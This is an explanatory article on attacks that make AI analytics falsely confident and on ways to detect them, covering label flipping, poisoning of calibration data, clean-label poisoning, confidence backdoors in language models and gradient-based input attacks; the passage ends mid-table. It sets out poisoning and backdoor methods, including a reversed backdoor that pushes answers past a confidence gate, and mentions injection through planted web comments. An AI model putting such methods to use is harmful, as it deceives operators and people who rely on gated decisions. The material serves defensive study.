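# Adversarial manipulation of AI analytics to produce false confidence, and how it can be detected

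## What it means for an analytic to be overconfident, and how an adversary can cause it

An analytic is a model or data-analysis tool whose output informs a decision by a person or another system. Examples include a neural network that marks tumours on a scan and a bank's fraud-scoring tool. The term also covers methods outside artificial intelligence. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kegelmeyer, 2023), a briefing from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, lists optimization, graph analysis, signal processing and statistical analysis among the analytics that need defending. Intelligence agencies have the same concern about their own products, and the US National Academies planned a workshop on the accuracy of machine-generated intelligence analysis and on adversaries who manipulate its inputs.

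Most analytics produce an answer and come with some indication of how far to trust it. This may be a confidence score, a number or phrase for how likely the answer is to be right, or an accuracy figure the developers measured before release. Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly dealt with causing wrong answers, but an adversary can also tamper with the indication of trust, so that people or software rely on an analytic more than its accuracy warrants.

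### Inflated scores and inflated performance estimates

An analytic's confidence score on a single answer can be too high, as when a diagnostic model gives 0.98 confidence to a diagnosis that is right in only six of ten similar cases. The performance estimate for the whole tool can also be too high, as when developers expect 90% accuracy and users get 60%. Either problem can occur without the other. Developers can overestimate the accuracy of a classifier that outputs no confidence scores, and a classifier can give 0.99 confidence to every one of its errors even when its owners know its accuracy exactly.

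The vocabulary of the field blurs this difference. Kegelmeyer (2017), in *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, sorts attacks by the adversary's goal, while conceding that researchers have no agreed scheme:

- In a quality attack, the adversary drives down the accuracy that the defender measures on the training data, whether or not accuracy on new data suffers. The defender then shelves a useful analytic or wastes time trying to improve it.
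- In a confidence attack, the adversary drives down accuracy on new data and need not disturb the accuracy measured on the training data. The aim is to have the defender "confidently deploy an ineffective analytic".
- In an evasion attack, the adversary wants a particular result on a particular future case, such as a malicious file that passes as harmless.

Sandia's "confidence attack" therefore inflates the performance estimate. It works because developers usually estimate accuracy by cross-validation, in which they train on part of the labelled data, test on the rest, and rotate the parts. If the adversary has tampered with the labels, the test data contains the same errors as the training data, so a model that has learned those errors scores well. Based on his label-flipping experiments, Kegelmeyer calls cross-validation "actually deceptive" under such tampering in *Adversarial Label Tampering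 in Machine Learning*.

Later machine-learning papers use similar terms for attacks on individual scores. In *Calibration Attacks*, Obadinma, Zhu and Guo (2024) alter an image to change a classifier's confidence without changing its label. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, use "confidence attack" for the same idea applied to models that answer questions about pictures. Not all of these attacks raise confidence. Obadinma and colleagues test four: one raises it, one lowers it, one lowers it on right answers and raises it on wrong ones, and one sets it at random. A large effect in such a paper may therefore reflect lost confidence, which is a different problem from overconfidence.

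Inflated confidence scores can also lead developers to overestimate a model's robustness. Developers often test robustness with a program that searches for small input changes that flip the model's answer, and many such programs use changes in the confidence score to guide the search. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out that when the score stays near 1.0 whatever the input, it provides almost no guidance. The search then stalls or fails, which makes the model look robust. Scores stuck at the bottom of their range have the same effect, so a model does not have to be overconfident to create this illusion.

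### Calibration and its averages

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the actual frequency of being right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions that each carry a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. In symbols, with Ŷ for the predicted answer, Y for the true one and P̂ for the confidence score, perfect calibration means

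$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Nobody can check that condition exactly on a finite set of cases, so researchers approximate it. They sort the n cases into M bins by confidence score (ten or fifteen bins is common), take the accuracy and the mean confidence within each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The result is the expected calibration error, or ECE:

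$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here B_m is the set of cases in bin m. An ECE of zero is a perfect score. Some papers report ECE as a fraction and others as a percentage.

Expected calibration error (ECE) uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues, 2026) provides an example that involves no attacker. In the study, several decision models, which choose from a fixed list of options and return a probability for each, answered 172 questions from Spanish specialty examinations. On the English versions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Microsoft-Decision-1 had similar ECEs, 0.062 and 0.073. But Luna's mean confidence was about 6 percentage points below its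 accuracy, while Microsoft's was about 7 points above. A defender looking for false confidence therefore needs the signed difference, mean confidence minus accuracy, as well as the ECE.

ECE is also an average, so a small group of badly scored cases can have little effect on it. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examines detectors that screen text for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker plants to hijack a language model. In one test, the detector Prompt-Guard-2 had an ECE of 0.062 over all cases, which would pass an ordinary audit, but 0.907 over the actual attacks. Since an adversary chooses which cases to tamper with, the overall average is a poor way to detect the damage.

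### Discrimination, and why it can part company with calibration

Discrimination is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) defines as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to outscore right ones.

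A model can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that is right 60% of the time and attaches 0.6 to every answer. Its ECE is zero, but its scores don't help a user decide which answers to check. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) reports a similar result in practice. Its probes, which predict when a language model will make one rare kind of error, had an ECE below 0.02 but an AUROC of only 0.47 to 0.66. They had learned how rare the error is but little about when it occurs.

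A model's confidence scores can also rank its answers well but be poorly calibrated. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so squeezing them all into the range from 0.95 to 0.99 without changing their order ruins calibration but doesn't affect AUROC. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, found that GPT-4.1-Mini ranked its answers competitively while its ECE exceeded 39% under every scoring method. The paper recommends choosing a method by its discrimination when the score is used to decide which questions the model should decline, and by its calibration when clinicians will read the number.

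That advice needs a qualification when an adversary is involved. An attacker who raises every confidence score without changing the ranking does not change AUROC, but more wrong answers will exceed any threshold the operator had already set.

### The confidence gate

Many systems turn a score into a decision with a confidence gate, a rule that accepts answers above a confidence threshold and rejects the rest or sends them to a person. A gate depends on both properties just described. The scores have to rank answers well, and the threshold has to keep the meaning it had when someone chose it.

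Madrid-García and colleagues tested a confidence threshold of 0.90 for accepting a model's answers. On Spanish-language examination questions, 76% of the answers from Jev 1.13, a decision model from TypeSafe AI, cleared the threshold, and 98.5% of those were right. The researchers also used written case descriptions of rheumatic diseases, with up to 18 candidate diagnoses each. On the 52 cases whose list contained the right diagnosis, 13 of Jev's answers cleared the same threshold, and 84.6% of those were right. Another model, Clef, had the lowest ECE of all on these cases (0.066), but only five of its answers cleared the threshold. Luna had a higher ECE (0.113) and the best AUROC of the decision models (0.876). It had 22 answers above the threshold, of which 95.5% were right. These samples are small, and the interval around Jev's 84.6% runs from 58% to 96%. Still, they show that the accuracy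 of answers above a threshold can change with the task, without any tampering. In a further 18 cases, the list did not contain the right diagnosis, yet at least one answer from six of the nine model set-ups would still have cleared the threshold.

Strict gates also discard many correct answers. Yona and colleagues simulate a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, which is within the range they find in the literature. To bring the error rate down to 5%, the operator must discard 52% of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%. Operators therefore always have a reason to welcome a change that lets more answers through.

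### A worked example

Suppose an analytic gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right. Its gate accepts 600 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and sends the other 380 to a reviewer. The analytic uses only two confidence scores, 0.968 for accepted answers and 0.526 for the rest. These scores match each group's actual accuracy, so the analytic is perfectly calibrated. An attacker then raises the scores of another 100 wrong answers above the gate's threshold, without changing any of the answers.

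| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over all 1,000 answers | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Answers accepted | 620 | 720 |
| Wrong answers among them | 20 | 120 |
| Accuracy of accepted answers | 96.8% | 83.3% |
| Answers sent to the reviewer | 380 | 280 |
| Share of those that are wrong | 47.4% | 28.6% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.149 |
| AUROC | 0.825 | 0.575 |

Monitoring overall accuracy does not reveal the change. The reviewer sees 100 fewer cases, and a smaller share of them are mistakes, so the tool appears to have improved. But if the reviewer catches every error they see, the number of wrong answers that affect a decision has risen from 20 to 120.

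The signed gap between mean confidence and accuracy is only 0.044, far smaller than the ECE, because underconfidence in the reviewer's pile partly cancels the overconfidence in the accepted answers. Removing 100 wrong answers from the reviewer's pile left it with a score of 0.526 on answers that are right 71% of the time. Checking the accepted answers alone would reveal the problem at once, but somebody would have to label a sample of them, which is the work the gate was meant to spare people.

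### Points of entry

An adversary can inflate confidence at six points between the raw data and the person who reads the result, and each requires a different kind of access.

To tamper with training labels, an attacker needs to write to the training data or supply some of it. Kegelmeyer (2014), in *Counter Adversarial Data Analytics (CADA)*, considers insiders and well-prepared outsiders, and says that Sandia must often depend on data over which its adversaries have extensive influence. This tampering, called poisoning, mostly threatens the performance estimate, but it can also affect individual scores. Obadinma and colleagues describe earlier work in which poisoned training data created a region of high confidence around chosen inputs that the model should not have recognised.

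Developers commonly correct a model's confidence scores after training, and an attacker can tamper with the data they use to do it. In temperature scaling, the simple method that Guo and colleagues recommend, developers divide the model's raw outputs by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. They fit T on labelled cases held out of training. An attacker who marked enough of the model's wrong answers in that held-out set as right would push the fit toward a smaller T. This would raise the confidence scores without changing the model or which answer ranks first.

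Conformal prediction has a similar weak point. It outputs a set of candidate answers guaranteed to contain the true one, say, 90% of the time, and uses calibration cases to set the cut-off for including an answer. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) shows how an adversary who alters a limited number of those cases can shift the cut-off, so that the sets exclude the true answer more often than the guarantee allows. Removing candidates from a set also makes the prediction look more certain, and *Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (2024) treats such removal as a threat in its own right.

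To change a model's parameters, an attacker needs write access to the model file or to the process that fine-tunes it, perhaps as a supplier. Kegelmeyer's 2023 briefing cites researchers who edited the weights of a face-recognition network directly. The network remained 99.35% accurate overall but identified new pictures of Morgan Freeman as Scarlett Johansson 91.51% of the time, so the overall figure, though correct, gave false assurance about one face. An attacker can also plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. *Uncertainty is Fragile* (2024) describes a backdoor that targets a language model's confidence.

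To attack through the input, an adversary must be able to alter a case before it reaches the analytic. Researchers showed that malware on a hospital system could intercept scans and insert a cancer, an example Kegelmeyer regards as proven realistic. To change the score subtly, the attacker also needs guidance on what to alter. White-box access provides that guidance directly through the model's parameters and gradients. With black-box access, the attacker gets it by sending queries and observing the scores returned. Inputs other than images can also be attacked. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) changes the links between nodes in a network to raise the confidence of models that classify those nodes.

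Kegelmeyer advises defenders to think carefully before they release anything more than the bare answer, since scores help attackers. He also shows that withholding scores keeps the operator from seeing how strongly the system favors its answer. In his example, a friend-or-foe system outputs "enemy tank", which might mean a weight of 0.7 on that label, or a weight of 0.4 with another 0.2 on a bus full of schoolchildren.

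Many analytics built on language models retrieve web pages or documents that strangers can edit, so an attacker may need only permission to post. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change only the text of a comment on a web page, but who knows the task and the right answer. The attack raised mean expected calibration error (ECE) across four decision models from 2.6% to about 36%. It also changed the models' answers, not just their confidence. Many of the new errors had high confidence scores, and a confidence threshold did not screen them out.

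The last method is to change the score after the model has produced it. Somebody with write access to the dashboard, the report template or the software between the model and the display can replace 0.62 with 0.97, or "possible" with "highly likely". Testing the model would not reveal the change, so the defender has to compare the displayed score with the one the model produced.

### Why an adversary might prefer false confidence to an obvious error

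When an analytic makes obvious errors, someone investigates and retrains or withdraws it, and the adversary loses the opening. A confidence attack in Sandia's sense is designed to keep the faulty tool in service. Inflating a score can similarly keep a single wrong answer from being caught, because an answer that would go to a reviewer with a low score may take effect without review. As the worked example shows, the attacker need not cause any new errors, since every analytic already makes some. Obadinma and colleagues consider such attacks hard to detect because the model's decisions appear as good as before.

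Ordinary training can also make an analytic overconfident. Guo and colleagues found that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by raising its confidence in those classifications. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) makes a parallel argument about language models trained with rewards for verifiably correct answers. Each reward further strengthens the chosen answer, and the model's confidence rises beyond what its accuracy supports. Inflated scores therefore do not prove an attack. Without a record of how the analytic scored on trusted cases before the suspected tampering, a defender may be unable to tell whether an attack or ordinary training inflated the scores.

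False confidence is not the best goal for every adversary. One who wants the defender to give up a useful tool should prefer a quality attack, and one who needs to get a single file through may not care what score it carries. Quiet tampering also takes effort. In his 2014 slides, Kegelmeyer reports that tentative attacks can help the defender and that an adversary must invest to be effective. In a later briefing, he asks researchers to write down an adversary's goal, knowledge, capabilities, costs and strategy before they claim a threat, and complains that most early work on evasion assumed an adversary who knew the model fully and could change any pixel. By that standard, false confidence is worth the effort mainly to an adversary who gains from the defender's continued reliance on the analytic and has lasting access to at least one of the six points of entry.

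## Experiments that tamper with training data or the model

Cross-validation normally gives developers a useful, slightly optimistic estimate of an analytic's accuracy. But it measures agreement with the recorded labels, which equals accuracy only when those labels are correct.

### Flipping labels at random and by cluster

In *Adversarial Issues in Machine Learning*, Kegelmeyer shows the effect of an adversary changing the labels. He trained an ensemble of bagged decision trees on 500 samples from a product-inspection data set, labelled "pass" or "fail" in roughly equal numbers. A decision tree classifies a case by applying a series of tests to its measurements. In bagging, developers train many trees, each on a random draw from the training data, and combine their predictions by voting. The trees tend to make different mistakes, so voting cancels many of them, and the ensemble is normally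 more accurate than its average tree.

Kegelmeyer flipped more and more training labels and rebuilt the ensemble as he went. He tracked the ensemble's cross-validated accuracy on the tampered training data, its accuracy on separate test data, and the average accuracy of its individual trees on that test data.

When he chose which labels to flip at random, the ensemble's test accuracy didn't drop noticeably until nearly 200 of the 500 labels were wrong. Its cross-validated accuracy, however, fell almost in proportion to the number of flips. Random flipping therefore lowers confidence, and a defender who looked only at cross-validated accuracy might have abandoned an analytic that still worked.

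Kegelmeyer then changed only how he chose which labels to flip. He grouped the training samples into clusters of similar cases, put the clusters in random order, and flipped every label in one cluster before starting on the next. Test accuracy fell almost in proportion to the number of labels flipped, and the ensemble did no better than its average tree, but cross-validated accuracy stayed fairly flat. With 100 labels flipped, test accuracy was about 60%, while cross-validation still estimated it at about 90%.

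This attacker only has to group similar cases and change a fifth of the labels, and needs neither access to the model nor gradients. In his 2014 slides, Kegelmeyer describes another attack that picks out statistically significant samples and lowers accuracy faster, with less tampering. He also calls the dip in cross-validated accuracy a "signature" that smarter attacks suppress. A defender can therefore use a dip to detect careless tampering, but can conclude very little from its absence.

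### Why clustered flips stay hidden

A simplified calculation shows how the two figures diverge. Suppose the untampered analytic would be right a fraction *a* of the time, and the adversary flips a fraction *f* of the labels.

If the flips are random, each false label sits among true ones and the trees outvote it. The analytic stays right at rate *a*. The held-out labels contain flips too, though, so cross-validation counts a right answer on a flipped case as an error and a wrong answer as a success. The measured accuracy is

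$$a(1-f) + (1-a)f$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.2, this comes to 74%, although the analytic is still right 90% of the time.

If the flipped labels are clustered, a flipped case in the held-out part has neighbours in the training parts with the same false label. The analytic learns that label and repeats it, and cross-validation counts the answer as correct. Measured accuracy therefore stays at 90%, while real accuracy now follows the formula and falls to 74%.

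Kegelmeyer's figure of about 60% is lower still, possibly because the flipped clusters covered more than a fifth of the test cases. The calculation explains why cross-validation misses the damage, but it doesn't account for all of it.

Clustering the flipped labels also keeps the ensemble's vote from correcting errors. A random draw of 500 samples with replacement contains about 63% of the distinct samples, and so a good part of any flipped cluster. Most trees then learn the same false region, so voting cancels few of their mistakes. Developers often use the share of trees that voted for an answer as its confidence score, so this attack, which Sandia designed to inflate a performance estimate, may also produce wrong answers with high confidence. Kegelmeyer measured accuracy, not vote shares, but shared errors would explain why the ensemble lost its advantage over a single tree.

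The experiment covers one data set and one kind of classifier, so the gap of 30 percentage points is an example of what can happen, not a typical value. The underlying weakness is more general and also affects developers who use tampered labels to fit a temperature or set the cut-off for conformal prediction.

A trusted reference set of 50 randomly chosen cases would expose a gap this large. An analytic with 90% accuracy would get fewer than 40 right only about 1% of the time, and one with 60% accuracy would get 40 or more right about 0.2% of the time. The hard part is obtaining 50 labels that the adversary could not access.

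### Repairing the labels

Sandia's own remedy is to repair the tampered data. An outlier measure scores how badly a sample fits with the rest of the data, for example by the share of its neighbours that have a different label. Kegelmeyer's team combined several of these measures into what it called ensembles of outlier measures. When these detect a flipped label, the defender flips it back and trains on the repaired data. In its 2014 slides, the team illustrated the method on data with 15% of the labels tampered, and claimed that it "can help remediate some attacks".

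Crussell and Kegelmeyer, in *Attacking DBSCAN for Fun and Profit*, used a similar remedy against a different attack. They attacked AnDarwin, a tool that detects plagiarised Android apps by grouping near-identical ones with DBSCAN, a common clustering method. The attacker adds data points designed to bridge two separate clusters, which makes DBSCAN merge them. Even a few merges greatly reduced the tool's accuracy. To find the added points, the researchers trained a model on outlier measures unrelated to the clustering. They also call their attack a "confidence attack", but they mean that the defender loses confidence in the tool, the reverse of Kegelmeyer's later definition.

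Sandia does not seem to have considered the problem solved. In his 2023 briefing, Kegelmeyer still writes that label flipping can "undetectably decrease accuracy", and he introduces his advice to defenders as "a distressingly shallow set of ideas".

A simpler repair method can fail when the adversary knows how it works. An online textbook from eCampusOntario describes a 2018 proposal by Paudice and colleagues, in which the defender checks the nearest neighbours of each training sample and, if a large enough share of them have the same label, gives the sample that label. Suppose the defender uses ten neighbours and requires eight to agree. The method corrects an isolated flipped label because most of the sample's neighbours are labelled correctly. But if the adversary flips a cluster of 25 samples, all ten neighbours of a sample in the middle may have the false label, so the method leaves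 that sample's label unchanged. A correctly labelled sample at the edge of the cluster may have eight falsely labelled neighbours, in which case the method changes its label to the false one.

An ensemble of measures is harder to evade than a single neighbour rule. But an adversary who knows the measures can run them on a private copy of the data and keep only the flips that pass. The defence still limits which flips the adversary can use, which may make the attack harder or less damaging. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* studies such adaptive attacks against defenders who remove outliers before training. It calculates an approximate upper limit on the harm an attacker can do, and constructs an attack that often comes close to that limit. The calculation assumes a large data set in which genuine outliers have little influence. Even under those conditions, an adaptive attacker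 can still do some harm when the defender removes outliers.

In 2014 Kegelmeyer was also working on a statistical test to distinguish random label errors from deliberate ones. Such a test would help because most large data sets contain honest mistakes, and a defender who treats each one as an attack will waste a lot of time. An adversary might still evade the test by imitating the pattern of honest mistakes.

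### Poisoning with correct labels

Checking labels does not reveal an attack in which every label is correct. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) introduced such an attack. For example, the attacker slightly changes a picture of a dog so that the network represents it internally much as it represents a particular picture of a fish. A trustworthy person then correctly labels the altered picture "dog". After training on it, the network tends to classify that picture of a fish as a dog.

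The attacker in this study knew the network and its parameters but not the rest of the training data. When the victim retrained only the network's last layer, the attack succeeded every time on a dog-versus-fish task, compared with 57% for an earlier method. Retraining the whole network made the attack harder, and its success rate with 50 poisoned pictures was at most 60%. The attack changes the network's answer, and any effect on confidence is incidental.

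Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022) showed in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* that an adversary could make leading uncertainty methods assign high confidence to out-of-domain inputs that they would otherwise have rejected. Out-of-domain inputs are unlike anything in the training data, such as a chest X-ray submitted to a classifier of animal photographs. None of the classifier's possible answers is right for the X-ray, so it should report low confidence and let a confidence gate reject the input.

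A year later, Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2023) achieved this by clean-label poisoning, in *Manipulating Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks via Targeted Clean-label Poisoning*. The attacker chooses one out-of-domain input and adds correctly labelled samples to the training data to make the model highly confident in the region around that input, without harming its performance on other cases. The researchers tested the attack on several standard image collections and on a system for detecting COVID-19 misinformation, and concluded that leading uncertainty methods could be "extremely vulnerable".

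To recognise an unfamiliar input, these methods need the model to be less confident where its training data offers no guidance. An adversary who can add to that data can exploit this by inserting misleading examples for a chosen kind of input. In the misinformation example, the software could then give a confident verdict on a new kind of claim that should go to a human moderator.

Of the training attacks described so far, this one comes closest to pure false confidence. A trusted reference set would probably miss it, because reference cases normally resemble the cases developers built the analytic for, and the damage lies outside that range. Adding some out-of-domain cases would help detect a model that is overconfident about unfamiliar inputs in general. It might not help against an attacker who prepared a single input, because the defender would have to test something very close to that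 input.

Defenders can instead clean the training samples. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, passed training images through a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. This erases small alterations but leaves the visible content largely intact. Across seven clean-label attacks, it reduced the success rate to between 0% and 16%, with a negligible loss of accuracy. All seven attacks aimed to cause wrong answers. The defence could also weaken an attack on confidence that depends on small alterations to images, but it would not correct flipped labels.

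### A backdoor in a language model's uncertainty

The poisoning that Zeng and colleagues describe targets a single input, whereas a backdoor lets an attacker change the model's confidence on any question by adding a trigger. *Uncertainty is Fragile* demonstrates a backdoor that makes four open language models (Qwen2-7B, Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Yi-34B) *less* confident.

The researchers took 500 multiple-choice questions from each of four collections, 2,000 in all. Each question had six options, including "I don't know" and "none of the above". They first recorded the answer each model gave to every question. Then they put a trigger into half of the questions and fine-tuned the model, which means they continued its training, to minimise a loss with two parts:

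$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(U_p \,\|\, P\bigr) + \mathcal{L}_c$$

Here P is the model's probability distribution over the options when the trigger is present, and U_p is the distribution the attacker wants. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far P is from U_p and is zero when they match. The researchers chose a uniform U_p, which gives all six options equal probability. The term L_c rewards the model for repeating its recorded answers, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. A successful attack gives all six options almost equal probability but keeps the original answer slightly more likely than the others.

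The experiment used three triggers: a short string inserted before the word "Answer:", a change from "Answer:" to "The answer is", and the prompt rewritten in Shakespearean style. On a fifth set of questions, not used in fine-tuning, the inserted string succeeded on 100% of questions for three models and on 97.2% for Yi-34B. The other triggers gave similar results. Accuracy on questions without the trigger did not reveal the attack.

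Each of those percentages is the lower of two success rates, one for each way the researchers measured uncertainty. The measures were entropy (how evenly the probability is spread over the options) and the size of the conformal prediction set. An attack succeeded if the trigger made the entropy higher or the set larger, and even a tiny increase in entropy counted. A rate of 100% therefore shows that the trigger works reliably, but not how much confidence it removes.

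The backdoor mostly survived changes in the task. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, the success rate fell to 76.8% for Mistral and stayed at 100% for the others. On medical licensing questions with four options instead of six, the rate fell to 57.2% for Mistral and stayed high for the others.

They also tested three defences on Mistral:

| Defence | Attack success afterwards |
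|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Further fine-tuning on 2,000 clean questions | 100% |
| Removing words that a second language model finds surprising | 98% |
| Setting the 20% of parameters nearest zero to zero | 76.8% |

Clean fine-tuning probably fails because clean questions never contain the trigger, so the training doesn't correct how the model behaves when the trigger appears. The word filter removes odd insertions, so it would detect even less if "Answer:" were changed to "The answer is" than it did with the inserted string.

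### Reversing the backdoor to raise confidence

The loss function works with any target distribution, so an attacker who wants false confidence can replace the uniform target with one that puts nearly all the probability on the model's preferred option. For example, a model might give its preferred option a probability of 0.50 and the other five options 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.05. The preferred option is the same in every row of this table.

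| | Confidence score | Entropy | Result at a gate of 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50 | 1.43 | Goes to a reviewer |
| Backdoor with a near-uniform target | 0.18 | 1.79 | Goes to a reviewer |
| Backdoor with a peaked target | 0.97 | 0.18 | Accepted |

The near-uniform backdoor does not affect whether this question is reviewed, because a reviewer would have seen it anyway. It causes harm when applied to questions the model would have answered confidently, by flooding reviewers with cases or leading the owner to think the model is useless. The peaked backdoor is harmful on questions where the model is uncertain, which usually include a large share of its wrong answers.

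The reversed attack would probably work. With a uniform target, the other part of the loss must keep the original answer ahead, whereas a peaked target already favours that answer, so both parts of the loss push in the same direction. If the target puts all its probability on one answer, the divergence reduces to the ordinary loss for training a model to give that answer. The attacker would then be training the model on its own answers, as if they were certainly right, whenever the trigger is present.

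The attacker would have to keep this effect from spreading to questions without the trigger, since general overconfidence would show up on a trusted reference set. The term L_c could cause such spreading, because it treats every recorded answer as certain. A more careful attacker would train the model to reproduce its original probabilities on clean questions. Success would also have to be measured by the number of wrong answers that pass the gate only because of the trigger, since many answers already have scores near 1 and raising 0.98 to 0.99 achieves nothing.

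All of this is an inference from the method, since *Uncertainty is Fragile* measures only attacks that raise uncertainty. No published experiment appears to have planted a backdoor that raises a language model's confidence without changing its answers. The inference is fairly strong for multiple-choice questions, where the confidence score is a single probability. It is weaker for longer text, because researchers do not agree on how to measure a model's uncertainty about a whole paragraph.

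### Backdoors that produce confident wrong answers

Ordinary backdoors, which change the answer, can also produce false confidence. Kegelmeyer (2018), in *A Brief Survey of Adversarial Concerns in Machine Learning and Deep Learning*, reproduces a well-known example in which a backdoored network classifies a stop sign as a speed-limit sign with a score of 0.947. High scores are expected because the attacker trains the network on many examples that always pair the trigger with the same false label. Kegelmeyer adds that such backdoors can survive when a customer adapts the network to a new task.

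*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a backdoor that exploits the user's uncertainty. The researchers fine-tuned a small language model on factual questions in which the user suggests an answer, for example that the capital of Peru might be Quito, and admits to being unsure. Normally the model gives the correct answer, Lima. If the prompt begins with a short secret phrase, the model states the user's suggestion as fact, right or wrong. A working backdoor does this on nearly all triggered prompts, while accuracy on other prompts stays at about 0.88. A user who takes the reply as independent confirmation would become more certain of a wrong answer, though the paper does not count this as an attack on confidence.

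Recent papers also use "poison" for attacks that don't tamper with training, such as the planted web comments in the study by Li and colleagues. In one test, Jev 1.13's accuracy fell from 94.79% to 36.81%, while its mean confidence was still 83.37%. The gap between confidence and accuracy was larger than in Sandia's experiment.

Customers who receive a finished model are unlikely to find a backdoor's secret phrase by trying out prompts. *ConfGuard* (2025) checks for unusually high confidence as a language model writes, which can be a sign that a backdoor is making it produce a fixed sentence. A model may also be unusually confident about text it saw in training, but the method raised few false alarms on such text. It might not detect a backdoor that only raises the confidence score of a one-letter answer, because the model then produces no fixed sentence.

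In 2023, Kegelmeyer advised customers to insist on the training data and white-box access for any system from a supplier, and then to inspect it. A customer could check the training data for flipped labels and search the parameters for a hidden trigger like the one in the 2026 study. He cautioned that "tools are scarce."

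## Experiments that alter inputs to classifiers

An adversary who cannot access the training data or the model may still be able to change the inputs. The attacks in this section alter an image, or the links in a network, just before classification. They leave the model intact, so testing it on a trusted reference set gives the same good results during the attack as before.

### How a small change raises confidence

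A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier's answer is the option with the highest probability, and that probability usually serves as the confidence score. The decision boundary consists of the inputs at which two options tie for the highest probability. Confidence is low for inputs near the boundary and high for inputs far from it. An ordinary adversarial attack pushes an input across the boundary to change the answer, whereas an overconfidence attack moves it away from the boundary to raise the confidence score.

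Suppose a network sees a picture of a dog and answers "cat" with a confidence of 0.60. An attacker who wants the network to be surer of this mistake can proceed as follows:

1. Compute the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower the probability of "cat".
2. Shift every pixel value by a tiny amount in the direction that raises it.
3. Check that the answer is still "cat", and take a smaller step if it isn't.
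4. Repeat until the confidence is high enough or the total change reaches a set limit.

Tiny shifts in an image's values can greatly raise a classifier's confidence because an image contains so many values. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. In a simplified linear classifier with an average weight of 0.001 on each value, shifting every value by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two logits by about 3, which raises a confidence of 0.60 to 0.97. On an ordinary screen, the shift is about 5 of the 256 brightness levels.

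Obadinma and colleagues express the overconfidence attack as a minimisation problem:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}}\; 1 - p_k(\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{x} - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; \arg\max_j p_j(\tilde{x}) = k$$

Here x is the original input, x̃ is the altered one, k is the classifier's answer to the original, and p_k is the probability it assigns to that answer. The first constraint keeps the change to any single pixel value within ε, and the second keeps the answer the same. The second is easy to satisfy when confidence is rising, because no other answer can be more probable than one with a probability above 0.5.

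The formula doesn't include the true answer, so the attacker doesn't have to know which answers are wrong. They can raise the confidence of every answer, since inflating the scores of right answers has no downside for them. But if this attack pushes every score above the threshold of a confidence gate, the error rate among accepted answers equals the classifier's overall error rate, and the attack can't raise it any further.

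### ACE: raising wrong answers and lowering right ones

An attacker who does know the true answers can exceed that limit. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) introduced ACE (Attack on Confidence Estimation), which raises confidence in wrong answers and lowers it in right ones, so its results combine both effects. ACE takes a single step along the gradient and, if the answer changes, halves the step up to 15 times.

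In the black-box version, the attacker computes the gradient on ten of their own networks and uses only the target's answers. Withholding confidence scores, as Kegelmeyer advises, would therefore not stop the attack.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested ACE on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They measured the error rate among accepted answers at every possible setting of the gate, from very strict to fully open, and averaged the results. If the scores ranked answers at random, this average would be about equal to the overall error rate.

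The table gives the black-box results as percentages. The top five rows use the ordinary softmax score. A deep ensemble averages the outputs of several separately trained networks. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several times with randomly chosen units switched off.

| Classifier | Overall error rate | Average error among accepted answers, no attack | With ε = 0.005 | With ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
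| ResNet50 | 24.0 | 7.0 | 43.7 | 45.7 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 22.3 | 6.9 | 18.5 | 30.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 28.2 | 9.0 | 23.7 | 31.8 |
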